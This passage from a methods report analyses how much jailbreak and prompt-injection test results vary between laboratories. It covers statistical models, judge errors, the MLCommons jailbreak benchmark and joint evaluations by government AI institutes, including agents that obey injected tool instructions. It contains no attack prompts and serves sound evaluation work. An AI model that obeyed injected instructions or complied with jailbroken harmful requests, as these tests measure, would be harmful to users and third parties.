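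Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Attack tests at higher temperatures may have more goals with intermediate probabilities, which would make the binomial formula more accurate. The laboratories can check this by running the test more than once. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the separate sources of variation, although additional runs made the score itself only slightly more precise.

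If each laboratory instead drew its own random sample of goals and collected one response per goal, the binomial formula would correctly describe the chance variation. But a laboratory effect would be harder to detect, because the goals would also differ between laboratories.

### Methods made for yes-or-no results

ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) states that the ISO 5725 series is mathematically unsuitable for yes-or-no data. The problem is less serious for an average over 200 goals, which roughly follows a normal distribution unless the rate is extreme, but it is serious for a secure model. If the true ASR is 1%, about one laboratory in seven will find no successes among 200 independent outcomes and will estimate a variance of zero from its own data.

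The measures ISO describes include *accordance*, the probability that two outcomes from the same laboratory are identical, and *concordance*, the same probability for two different laboratories. They are easy to understand but can hide large differences. For the six laboratories, accordance is 63.8% and concordance is 63.4%, even though the ASRs range from 18% to 34%. Both measures are also meant for repeated tests of one sample, not for tests of 200 different goals.

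**Beta-binomial models.** Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, assume that each laboratory has its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Each laboratory's number of successes then follows a binomial distribution. In one of their examples, ten laboratories each tested a sample for *Listeria* bacteria five times. Eight detected the bacteria every time, and two did so only three times. The chi-squared test is unreliable with so few repeats.

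In this model, a + b equals the repeatability variance of a single outcome divided by the between-laboratory variance. For the six laboratories, these variances are 0.181 and 0.0021, which gives a ≈ 21 and b ≈ 66. If those values were exact, 95% of laboratories would have a long-run ASR between about 16% and 34%. Takeshita and Suzuki invert the ratio when they estimate a and b, so their printed confidence intervals are not a reliable guide.

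The between-laboratory share of the total variance depends on the unit of analysis. It is only about 1% for a single outcome, but 70% for a rate from 200 goals. Reporting only the 1% would make the laboratory effect look negligible.

**Probability-of-detection models.** ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023), also known as ISO/TS 27878, is for tests that detect a substance at several concentrations. An S-shaped curve describes how the probability of a positive result rises with the concentration x:

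Pᵢ(x) = H + (L − H) / [1 + (x / (aᵢC))^B]

L and H are the lowest and highest probabilities, B is the steepness, and C is the midpoint for an average laboratory. The factor aᵢ shifts laboratory i's curve left or right, and the variance of ln aᵢ measures the spread between laboratories.

An attack study could replace the concentration with the number of calls to the model. A laboratory with a = 1.5 would then need 1.5 times as many calls as an average laboratory to reach the same share of goals. L would allow for the judge's false positives, and H for goals the attack never reaches. The method assumes the curve has the same shape at every laboratory, which may not be true if their judges differ.

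ISO requires at least eight laboratories, four concentrations and eight repeats at each, and recommends five concentrations and 12 repeats. At least two concentrations should give positive results between 20% and 80% of the time. ISO's example does not meet this condition. Eighteen laboratories tested corn products for gluten, and the share of positive results jumped from 1% at the lowest concentration to 98% at the next. Such data contain little information about differences between laboratories. An attack study would have the same problem if attacks reached almost no goals at one budget and nearly all of them at the next.

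**Logistic mixed models.** These models are more flexible because they can include the goals as well as the laboratories. A suitable one for an attack study would be

ln[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = μ + Lᵢ + Gⱼ + Dᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that laboratory i succeeds on goal j. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Lᵢ is the laboratory effect, Gⱼ is how easy the goal is, and Dᵢⱼ allows a laboratory to do unusually well or badly on a particular goal. The software estimates a variance for each of the three.

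Because the effects act on the odds, the predicted rates always stay between 0% and 100%. Laboratory 5's odds of success are about 1.8 times those of the other five laboratories. If the same factor applied to other models, laboratory 5 would report 3.6% where the others report 2%, and 65% where they report 50%. A gap that varies with the rate in this way is more plausible than a constant difference of 12 points.

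NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, recommends considering mixed models of this family for AI evaluations. NIST applied them to results from 22 AI models on three sets of questions. The report distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Like Zhou and colleagues, it finds that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. For accuracy on all similar questions, the mixed models gave narrower intervals than the simpler methods.

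The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of AI models had the same average score, about 83%, on two sets of reasoning tasks. On one set, some questions were much harder than others, but the models answered each question fairly consistently. On the other, the questions differed less in difficulty, and the answers to any one question were less consistent. In an attack study, the second pattern would produce more variation between repeats even if the ASR were the same.

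The announcement doesn't describe a laboratory effect, so adding Lᵢ is our proposal. The extra assumptions, such as normally distributed effects, are hard to check with six or eight laboratories. We suggest using ISO's ordinary formulas when every laboratory has completed all its repeats and the rates are between about 10% and 90%. The logistic model is better for secure AI models and incomplete data.

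### Swap parts of the test to find the cause

If the laboratory effect is large, the results for other models may give a first clue to what went wrong. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) analyses measurements from five laboratories on rats exposed to different doses of nanomaterials. The method fits a straight line for each laboratory and tests whether the lines differ in height or slope. For one protein-related measurement, the lines differed only in height, which suggests a difference in the baseline. For an enzyme, they differed in both height and slope.

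The same distinction helps identify judge errors. The earlier formula gives a measured rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, where a is the true rate and FPR and TPR are the judge's false and true positive rates. If laboratory 5's judge has an FPR 15 points higher than the others' but the same TPR, it will add about 14 points at a true rate of 5%, 12 at 22% and 7.5 at 50%. An excess that is largest for the most secure models therefore suggests that the judge is the cause, since a stronger attack might leave those models almost unaffected.

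To locate the cause more directly, we propose that two laboratories exchange parts of the test, starting with the last step and working backwards. This borrows an idea from ISO/TS 27878, which describes a factorial design in which laboratories vary conditions, such as the batch of a chemical, to separate their effects. The example below compares laboratory 5 (34%) with laboratory 2 (22%).

**1. Exchange judges.** Each laboratory applies the other's judge to its own stored responses. Suppose the results are:

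| | Laboratory 5's judge | Laboratory 2's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 5's responses | 34% | 29% |
| Laboratory 2's responses | 24% | 22% |

Laboratory 5's judge is more lenient by 5 points on one set of responses and by 2 on the other. If the laboratories had exchanged judges in only one direction, they would have missed this difference between the two sets. With the same judge, a gap of 7 points remains, so the judge explains only part of the gap between the laboratories.

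The laboratories should first run each judge several times on the same responses. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a judge that graded identical material twice and gave average scores of 0.492 and 0.411. If laboratory 5's judge varied that much, the 5-point difference could be due to chance. If the judges are consistent, the laboratories can compare individual verdicts. Suppose the judges from laboratories 2 and 5 disagree on 14 responses, with laboratory 5's judge accepting 12 of them and laboratory 2's accepting the other two. If the two judges were equally lenient, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

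**2. Exchange stored responses.** Each laboratory sends its stored responses to the other, which scores them with its own software. Laboratory 5 got 29% for its own responses. If laboratory 2 gets 22% for them with its own judge, the fault is probably in laboratory 5's scoring software, which might, for example, cut off long responses before the judge sees them. If laboratory 2 also gets 29%, the two laboratories' responses differ, and the cause must be in the attack prompts or the tested model.

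The first two stages require no new calls to the tested model. The laboratories can therefore carry them out months later, even if the provider has withdrawn the model, as long as they kept the responses and can still run the judges.

**3. Exchange attack prompts.** Each laboratory sends both sets of prompts to the model and collects new responses, which laboratory 2's judge then scores. Laboratory 5 must rerun its own prompts too, because some may have worked only by luck. Suppose its own prompts again give 29% and laboratory 2's prompts give 23%. The difference in prompts then accounts for about 6 of the remaining 7 percentage points. If both sets had given 29%, the laboratories would need to compare their settings, system prompts and access to the model.

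This stage is less precise than the other two because the new responses vary by chance. If the standard deviation between repeats is 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With three runs for each set of prompts, that falls to about 1.2 points, so a difference of 6 points would be clear. The remaining 1-point difference, between 23% and 22%, could easily be chance. A frozen model is preferable for this stage.

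When the laboratories find the cause, the organiser should correct the protocol and repeat the affected runs. For example, if laboratory 5's prompts were stronger because the protocol let each laboratory choose its own helper model, the new version should name one. Subtracting 12 points from all of laboratory 5's results would not be a valid correction, since the effect of stronger prompts or a lenient judge can be quite different from one model to another.

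## Compare models when laboratories differ

In the invented study, six laboratories measured attack success rates (ASRs) from 18% to 34% for model A. Someone choosing between two models may not need to know which rate is right if the laboratories agree on which model is more vulnerable. Suppose the six laboratories also test model B with the same 200 goals and protocol.

| Laboratory | Model A | Model B | A − B |
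|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

All six laboratories find model A more vulnerable, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so their mean of 8 points has a standard error of 3.5/√6, or about 1.4. With only six, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 4 to 12 points.

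Comparing rates from separate reports is much less reliable. Laboratory 1 got 18% for A and laboratory 5 got 22% for B, so a reader with only those figures would think B was more vulnerable. There are 30 ways to take A's rate from one laboratory and B's from another. Three of them reverse the order, and one gives a tie. The standard deviation of the difference is about 7 points, twice as large as when both rates come from the same laboratory. Rates from two separate reports would therefore have to differ by about 14 points to be good evidence of a difference between the models.

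### What cancels and what does not

The earlier formula for teams of attackers also applies to laboratories. Each rate is the sum of an overall average, a laboratory effect L, a model effect M, a laboratory-by-model interaction I and a chance error e. Within laboratory i, the difference between the models is

A − B = (M_A − M_B) + (I_iA − I_iB) + (e_iA − e_iB)

The laboratory effect cancels out because it adds the same amount to both rates, but the interaction remains. It arises when something in a laboratory's set-up affects one model more than the other. For example, a limit on response length might cut off B's long answers before they become harmful but leave A's short ones intact.

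The laboratories can estimate the interaction if they repeat the test. Suppose repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each model. The variance of the differences is 12.4 squared percentage points, of which chance contributes 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. The other 7.9 comes from the two interaction terms, so each has a standard deviation of √(7.9/2), or about 2 points. If the laboratories used the binomial formula instead, they would miss this interaction, just as they would miss part of the laboratory effect described earlier, because the formula gives a chance variance of 15.8, which is more than the total of 12.4.

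Some of this interaction may come from the choice of scale. The other five laboratories average 22% for A and 15% for B. If laboratory 5's set-up multiplies the odds of success by 1.8 for both models, the laboratory should get about 34% for A and 24% for B. The gap then grows from 7 points to 10, although the set-up favours neither model. The logistic model described earlier avoids this problem.

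A laboratory that works alone cannot distinguish its own interaction from a real difference between the models, however often it repeats the test. In *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* (2023), Jaljuli, Kafkafi and colleagues repeated 152 comparisons between mouse strains in three laboratories. The comparisons, of traits such as body weight and distance travelled, came from five published studies, each done in one laboratory. Allowing for the interaction, they classed 53 of the differences as replicable and 99 as not. The original studies had reported 59 of those 99 as statistically significant.

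The team then widened the original margins of error by an estimate of the interaction. This reduced unreplicable findings from 59 to 12, but also reduced the replicable differences detected from 46 to 35. Testing more mice would not have had the same effect, because a larger sample reduces only the error from variation between animals. The result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the team used the same three laboratories both to estimate the interaction and to judge which differences were replicable. With an estimate from a separate database, which covered fewer comparisons, unreplicable findings fell from 30 to 14 and replicable ones from 30 to 29.

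An AI laboratory could make the same adjustment. With one run per model, the measured difference between models has a standard error of 2.1 points from chance alone, so the laboratory would claim that the models differ if it measured a difference above about 4 points. Adding the interaction raises the standard error to 3.5 points and the threshold to about 7. Laboratories 1 and 3, which measured differences of 5 and 6 points, could then no longer claim from their own data that the models differ. But somebody must first run a joint study to estimate the interaction.

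### A judge that all the laboratories share

Laboratories can also agree because they all make the same mistake. Suppose attacks really succeed 12% of the time on both models, and all six laboratories use a judge that recognises 90% of the successes. Model A tends to explain at length what it is refusing to do, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its failures. Model B refuses in one sentence, and the judge wrongly flags only 6%. The expected ASRs are

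A: 0.90 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.88 = 0.24

B: 0.90 × 0.12 + 0.06 × 0.88 = 0.16

These are the averages in the table, so the whole 8-point difference could come from the judge. If it does, adding laboratories would only narrow the interval around a difference that does not exist. The scatter between laboratories would not reveal the error, because the error is the same in all of them.

Kishore built a bias of this kind into simulated ratings of learners' texts by making the AI raters reward long texts more than the human raters did. The AI raters' combined scores still had a reliability of 0.93 and agreed with the human scores about as well as conventional standards require. The bias showed only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with text length.

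Some evidence suggests that real judges have this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. The judges' accuracy depended on the combination of model, attack and topic, and was often close to chance. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the four judges were probably much more accurate on ordinary refusals. But for comparing models, the variation in errors between models matters more than the overall accuracy.

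Random errors are less of a threat. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) ran 1,000 simulations that flipped verdicts at random, at rates based on observed disagreement, and the models' ranking hardly changed (the average rank correlation was at least 0.93). The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

A laboratory needs human labels for each model to find a shared bias. It can first calculate how much the judge's false positive rates would have to differ between the models to explain the result, which is about 9 points in the example. With 200 labelled failures per model, the laboratory could measure that difference to within about 6 points. If the two rates were equal, the judge's false positives could not explain the whole gap. Using a second judge of a different design costs less than human labelling but is a weaker check, since both judges might misclassify the same style of answer.

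### Eight models in one paired test

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which the benchmark consortium MLCommons published in October 2026, compares models on the same requests with the same judge, although it has one organiser instead of several laboratories. It covers eight open-weight models, three small ones and five with more than 31 billion parameters. Each model received 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first in plain form and then after jailbreaks had transformed them. The results include 11 jailbreaks, and the developers left out a twelfth because of a fault in the judge.

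Across all models, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The difference, 7.57 points, is the benchmark's "resilience gap". The largest increases were for violent crimes (1.56% to 16.67%) and indiscriminate weapons (3.65% to 17.85%). The rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

The average combines different results for small and large models. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, and Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. If all eight models count equally, these figures imply a mean gap of about −0.5 points for the five large models, so the small models account for the entire overall increase.

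MLCommons offers several explanations for the negative gaps but cannot yet choose between them. A model may have failed to understand the disguised request, in which case a more capable successor could be more vulnerable. It may have refused because it recognised the style of the jailbreak, in which case an unfamiliar style might succeed. Or the judge may have failed to decode a harmful answer, which would make the model look more secure than it is.

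The choice of requests may also have contributed. The developers ran about 12,000 public prompts on 12 models and kept only those for which the judge flagged at least two responses. They then favoured prompts that most models had answered safely, and two people picked the final 24 per hazard. The judge raises many false alarms, so keeping only flagged prompts may have favoured requests that provoke them, which would inflate the baseline rate measured without an attack. Chance could also explain the smallest gaps. Each model gave one response to each plain request, so at a rate of 11% the usual margin of error for the baseline alone is about 4 percentage points.

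The protocol also treated one model differently. The developers tuned each attack's settings on three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which was later one of the eight tested. They also used Qwen to help write the prompts for one attack. MLCommons acknowledges that Qwen's gap may be too large as a result. This is an interaction between model and protocol, so repeating the test would not remove it.

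The developers could not reproduce some published attack success rates. Their explanations include different definitions of success, newer models that resist old attacks, and attacks that transfer poorly between models.

For similar reasons, they warn against comparing version 1.0 with version 0.5, where the gap was 19.8 points. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the fall to 7.57 points may not reflect progress. The small models' gap of about 21 points is close to the old figure, so adding large models with small or negative gaps could explain much of the fall.

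### What a relative grade removes

The benchmark grades each model by dividing its unsafe-response rate by that of a reference system. The grade is "Very Good" for a ratio up to 0.5, "Good" from 0.5 to 1.5, "Fair" up to 3 and "Poor" from 3 upwards. "Excellent" instead requires an unsafe-response rate of 0.1% or less. MLCommons argues that dividing by the reference offsets some of the judge's error that is common to all systems, but acknowledges that errors may also vary between systems.

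Division does remove an error that multiplies every rate by the same factor. If a judge misses a fifth of the successes on every model and raises no false alarms, all rates fall by a fifth and the ratios stay the same. But false alarms shrink the ratio between two rates, as described earlier, and this can change a grade. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones:

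| | True rate | Measured rate | True ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 2% | 16.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Tested model | 8% | 21% | 4 ("Poor") | 1.3 ("Good") |

A model that never gave an unsafe response would have a measured rate of 15% and a ratio of 0.9, so it could not be rated above "Good". Subtraction works better here because the false alarms cancel except for a reduction in scale, which turns a true difference of 6 points into a measured difference of 4.5. Both methods preserve the order of the models when the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, but neither can restore the order when the error rates differ enough to reverse it.

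The choice of reference can also distort the grades. The reference is the second-best of the three small models on plain requests, and small models deteriorated most under attack. If each grade uses the reference's rate in the same condition, a model's grade can improve under attack even when its own rate does not change. For example, a model with a constant rate of 12% would be "Good" when the reference's rate is 10% and "Very Good" when it is 31%.

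The resilience gap cannot replace the grade for ranking models by security under attack. A model whose rate of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 11% under attack has a larger gap than one whose rate rises from 20% to 22%, but the second model gives unsafe answers twice as often under attack. The grades are reasonable for coarse distinctions within one edition of the benchmark, but they do not justify ranking models within a grade or comparing grades across editions. MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard until it can publish them with margins of error.

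### How far a ranking generalises

MLCommons describes version 1.0 as a design study, a term from generalizability theory. This theory, which educational testers have long used, measures how far a score depends on the particular tasks, examiners or other conditions of a test. Its main statistic is the generalizability coefficient:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

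The variance between models is the part that would remain after averaging over every condition of interest, such as all competent laboratories. The error variance comes from interactions and chance, which can change the models' relative positions, and it shrinks as the study averages over more conditions. A G near 1 means that the ranking would probably hold under different conditions, while a G near 0 means that it mostly reflects the particular conditions studied.

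In the invented example, the variance between models is about 31 squared points, and the interaction and chance together add 6.2 per laboratory. G is therefore 31/(31 + 6.2) = 0.83 for a single laboratory and 0.97 for the average of six. A stricter coefficient, for readers who need the rates themselves, also counts the laboratory effect as error. Its variance is about 18, which lowers the coefficient for one laboratory to 31/(31 + 6.2 + 18) = 0.56. These values only illustrate the arithmetic, because two models are too few for serious estimates.

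*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found the same contrast in real data. The averaged ratings of seven AI models ranked texts reliably on most of 13 measures, but their absolute levels were reliable on fewer than half.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calculated G for the safety of AI models. The study tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several calls. The tests involved no attacker and used benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

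Across 60,112 responses, two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point each. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect depended strongly on the model. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

G was 0.251 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.879) for an overall safety score averaged over four benchmarks and four scaffolds, or ways of running the model. Lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while this G implies an error of about 4.5 points in each model's average. Most of the error came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51.

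The interval is wide because only five models had complete data, and it is consistent with anything from a useless score to a very good one. The estimate also varied with the choice of data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and 0.00 before faulty records were excluded. The study therefore does not establish whether the overall score is reliable, and nobody should base a deployment decision on the score yet, as Gringras also concludes.

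The low value also does not mean that laboratories would disagree about jailbreaks. One model can really be less biased and more sycophantic than another, and a reader interested in one of these properties should treat that difference as information rather than error. A study of attacks would need to calculate its own G, with laboratories and attacks as the conditions.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nine benchmarks of AI agents' abilities from a public leaderboard. G was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models regardless of scaffold. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the values for models by at most 0.10, because extra tasks do not average out the interaction between model and scaffold. The estimates for single benchmarks are imprecise,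 as each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the same reasoning applies to laboratories. When the interaction between model and laboratory dominates the error, adding another laboratory improves a study more than adding a thousand goals.

### When to say that one model is more robust

The following rules are a proposal for anyone who wants to publish such a claim.

1. Compare rates that the same laboratories measured in the same few days, with the same goals, attack, number of attempts and judge. Do not rank models from separate reports unless the gap is larger than laboratories commonly differ by, which was 14 points in the example.

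2. Calculate the interval from the differences that the laboratories found, and not from the total number of responses. A laboratory working alone should add an estimate of the interaction from an earlier joint study. If none exists, it should limit the claim to its own set-up.

3. Check the judge against human labels for each model, and state whether uneven errors could explain the gap.

4. Decide before the test what difference would matter. The interval of 4 to 12 points supports the claim that B is more robust than A under this protocol, but not that the difference is at least 5 points. If an interval includes zero, that does not make the models equal. For a claim of equality, the whole interval has to lie within a small margin fixed in advance, such as the 2 points either way that Gringras used for scaffolds.

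5. Name the attack and the budget. If one model does better against jailbreaks and the other against prompt injection, report both results. A claim about overall robustness requires the same order under every attack in the protocol, or weights that the organiser set before seeing the results.

6. Allow for the number of comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally robust, about two pairs would still differ at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 45.

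These rules will often leave some models unranked. Suppose a third model, C, has an average rate of 20%, and its differences from A and from B are both 4 points with a margin of 5. The study shows that B is more robust than A, but ranking C second would also imply that C is less robust than B and more robust than A, which the study did not show. C cannot be given a shared rank either, because it would have to share one with both A and B, which differ from each other.

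The laboratories should instead publish a partial ranking, which lists the pairs of models whose order the data support. With many models, the list may separate a few strong and weak ones from a large group in the middle. Hardy and colleagues found that for many neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the probability that one was really better than the other was close to one half.

Very secure models may be impossible to rank. If attacks on two models all fail across 200 goals, either model could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 1.5%. To separate them, the laboratories would need a stronger attack, more attempts per goal or many more goals.

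## Learn from joint tests of AI models already carried out

The closest things to an interlaboratory study of AI security are three joint exercises by a network of government institutes and a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. None of them is known to have produced an estimate of between-laboratory variance. In several cases, a small addition to the design would have been enough to produce one, and in one case the teams probably already had the data.

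The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in late 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the network's ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while several others only translated prompts, labelled responses or helped with the analysis. The published records show no model runs by Canada or Kenya. An exercise with ten participants may therefore include only one laboratory, if a laboratory is a participant that runs the models itself.

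| Exercise | Who ran the tested models | Same protocol? | Spread between laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Prompting not fully agreed beforehand | Not reported |
| Ten languages, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Yes, apart from small differences in computing environment | Not reported |
| Agents, July 2025: leaks and fraud | Singapore; Korea and France ran variations | Only in part | Not reported |
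| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Yes, for the baseline runs | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Both companies | No, each used its own tests | Cannot be calculated |

### The pilot and the ten-language test

The pilot used three benchmarks and Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept". The US institute ran a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, which measures ability rather than resistance to attack. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The three leading institutes could have estimated the spread between laboratories by all running the same benchmark twice and publishing each score.

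The main lesson was to agree on prompts and software at the start. The institutes did this for the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, and according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), it made the results quicker to review. Only one laboratory, the UK's, then ran the tests. It collected 800 samples from Mistral Large on one set of hacking tasks and 130,000 on another.

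The larger part of the exercise tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 English prompts, of which 251 were jailbreaks or prompt injections and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property and crime. The institutes produced over 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and had a third model judge the responses. Each institute then labelled the responses in one to three languages, usually its own.

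The judge and the human labellers disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four languages, including English and Kiswahili. These differences could come from how well the judge copes with each language or from how each laboratory labelled the responses, and the two effects cannot be separated. Japan's institute labelled the Japanese responses and Kenya's the Kiswahili ones, so unusually strict labellers in Japan would also raise the disagreement rate for Japanese.

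The institutes applied the criteria differently. Canada's labeller assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test piracy no longer tested it. In another case, the French and English responses were similar, but only the French labeller thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

The prompts also differed. The Cantonese set had 148 and the Farsi set 248, and neither included the 251 jailbreaks and injections. That category caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages where the institutes tested it, so its absence alone could explain the low figure for Cantonese.

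Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of mismatches between English and another language came from real differences in the responses, not from the labellers. However, the labellers decided which explanation applied, and some of the "real" differences may be due to chance, since the analysis used a single run per language.

To separate the two effects, a second institute could have labelled about 100 responses in each language. Presumably, Canada could have found French speakers and Singapore could have found Mandarin speakers. Every institute could also have labelled the same 100 English responses.

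### Two repeated runs without a published comparison

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts, with Singapore's settings, to test whether the computing environment affected the results. This was a real interlaboratory comparison, though with only two laboratories per language. Vij and colleagues do not present the results side by side.

The chapter by Japan's institute reports that the jailbreaks and injections had an attack success rate (ASR) of 63.7% in Japanese and 26.3% in English against one model, and 33% and 23% against the other. The joint analysis reports that only about half of the responses to these prompts were acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, which implies an ASR of about 50%. The 14-point gap between this figure and Japan's 63.7% might be a laboratory effect, or it might arise because the joint figure is rounded and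 based on human labels, while Japan's may be based on the judge's verdicts.

Singapore had repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use one run. Publishing those repeats and both institutes' rates on the Japanese test would have let readers estimate the variation between laboratories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Singapore's average was 50% and Japan's 56%, each from two runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points between repeats. By the earlier formula, the between-laboratory variance would be 6²/2 − 2²/2 = 16, a standard deviation of 4 points.

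Japan's chapter also shows how the judge's errors varied between models. Human labellers found 81 of the first model's 400 responses to one group of prompts unacceptable, and 30 of the second model's 400. The judge flagged 41 (51%) of the first model's unacceptable responses and 11 (37%) of the second's. It never flagged a response that the labellers accepted, which is unusual. The labellers could see the judge's verdict and the model's name, so they may have deferred to the judge when it flagged a response. Japan's institute recommended hiding both from labellers in future.

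### Agents: the same transcripts labelled twice

The third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The user asked for something harmful in 93 tasks, a tool returned an injected instruction in 38, and the request was harmless but ambiguous or risky in 25.

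One judge model disagreed with the human labellers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second on 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than in the ten-language test, probably partly because an agent's actions are harder to assess than a single answer. Singapore also kept the judges' verdicts off the main labelling sheet this time, which may have made labellers more willing to disagree. The models and tasks changed too, and the exercise cannot show how much each change contributed.

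The main result was a pass rate, which averaged about 46% for model A and 23% for model B. It can't be converted into an ASR, because an agent failed an injection task if it either obeyed the injected instruction or refused the user's harmless request.

The appendices contain a comparison that the institutes do not seem to have planned. Singapore labelled the English results, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked the labels. Japan and Australia then each published English pass rates, shown here with the number of tasks.

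| English tasks | Model A, Japan | Model A, Australia | Model B, Japan | Model B, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud (64) | 58% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Harmful request, leak (29) | 31% | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Injection, fraud (13) | 31% | 31% | 15% | 23% |
| Injection, leak (25) | 84% | 84% | 4% | 4% |
| Ambiguous request, leak (25) | 68% | 72% | 28% | 12% |

The figures are so close that Japan's letters for the models almost certainly match those in the main text, although its institute warns that they may not. Five of the ten pairs of figures agree, and four differ by a single task. The tenth, for model B on ambiguous requests, differs by 16 points, or four tasks. Australia's institute attributes its low figure mainly to failed tool calls, so the two institutes may have counted technical failures differently. A protocol should state whether such failures count as passes,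 count as fails or are excluded.

The agreement is encouraging, but independent laboratories would probably agree less. The institutes were checking existing labels rather than assigning their own from scratch, and they apparently worked from the same transcripts, so the comparison does not measure differences in how they run the models.

Korea's institute ran model A itself, five times at each of 11 temperatures, and found no significant effect of temperature. If Singapore's institute had used one of those temperatures and the same tasks and judges, the two institutes' rates would have given a between-laboratory comparison, with real repeats from Korea's institute.

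### Three institutes with one baseline

The cybersecurity part of the third exercise came closest to the design in ISO 5725. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking exercises from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode. For the baseline runs, they agreed on the temperature, the tools, a maximum run length and ten attempts per task. The tests measured the agents' capabilities rather than their resistance to attackers, but the same design would suit tests of resistance.

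The three institutes ran the baseline to make sure that their set-ups were consistent, but Seah and colleagues do not report how closely the results agreed. Their statistical model includes effects for the task, benchmark, tested model, temperature, prompt, tools and length limit, but not for the institute. If the institutes kept their baseline results separately, adding that effect would give an estimate of the variance between laboratories without any new runs. With three laboratories, the estimate would be very rough, but it would still be enough to detect a large inconsistency. If the laboratory effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half to six times its estimated value.

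The missing term could also affect the other findings. After running the baseline, each institute varied different settings. If one institute's results with a new prompt are compared with a baseline that includes the other institutes' runs, the effect of the prompt is mixed with the effect of the laboratory.

The transcripts suggest possible sources of laboratory effects. In one task, the agent's virtual machine could not find a website that opened normally in a browser. Another laboratory with a different network might not have had this fault, so comparing laboratories could expose it. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named the wrong file. Every laboratory would have had that fault, so comparing their results would not have exposed it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of model E's failures and 40% of model F's.

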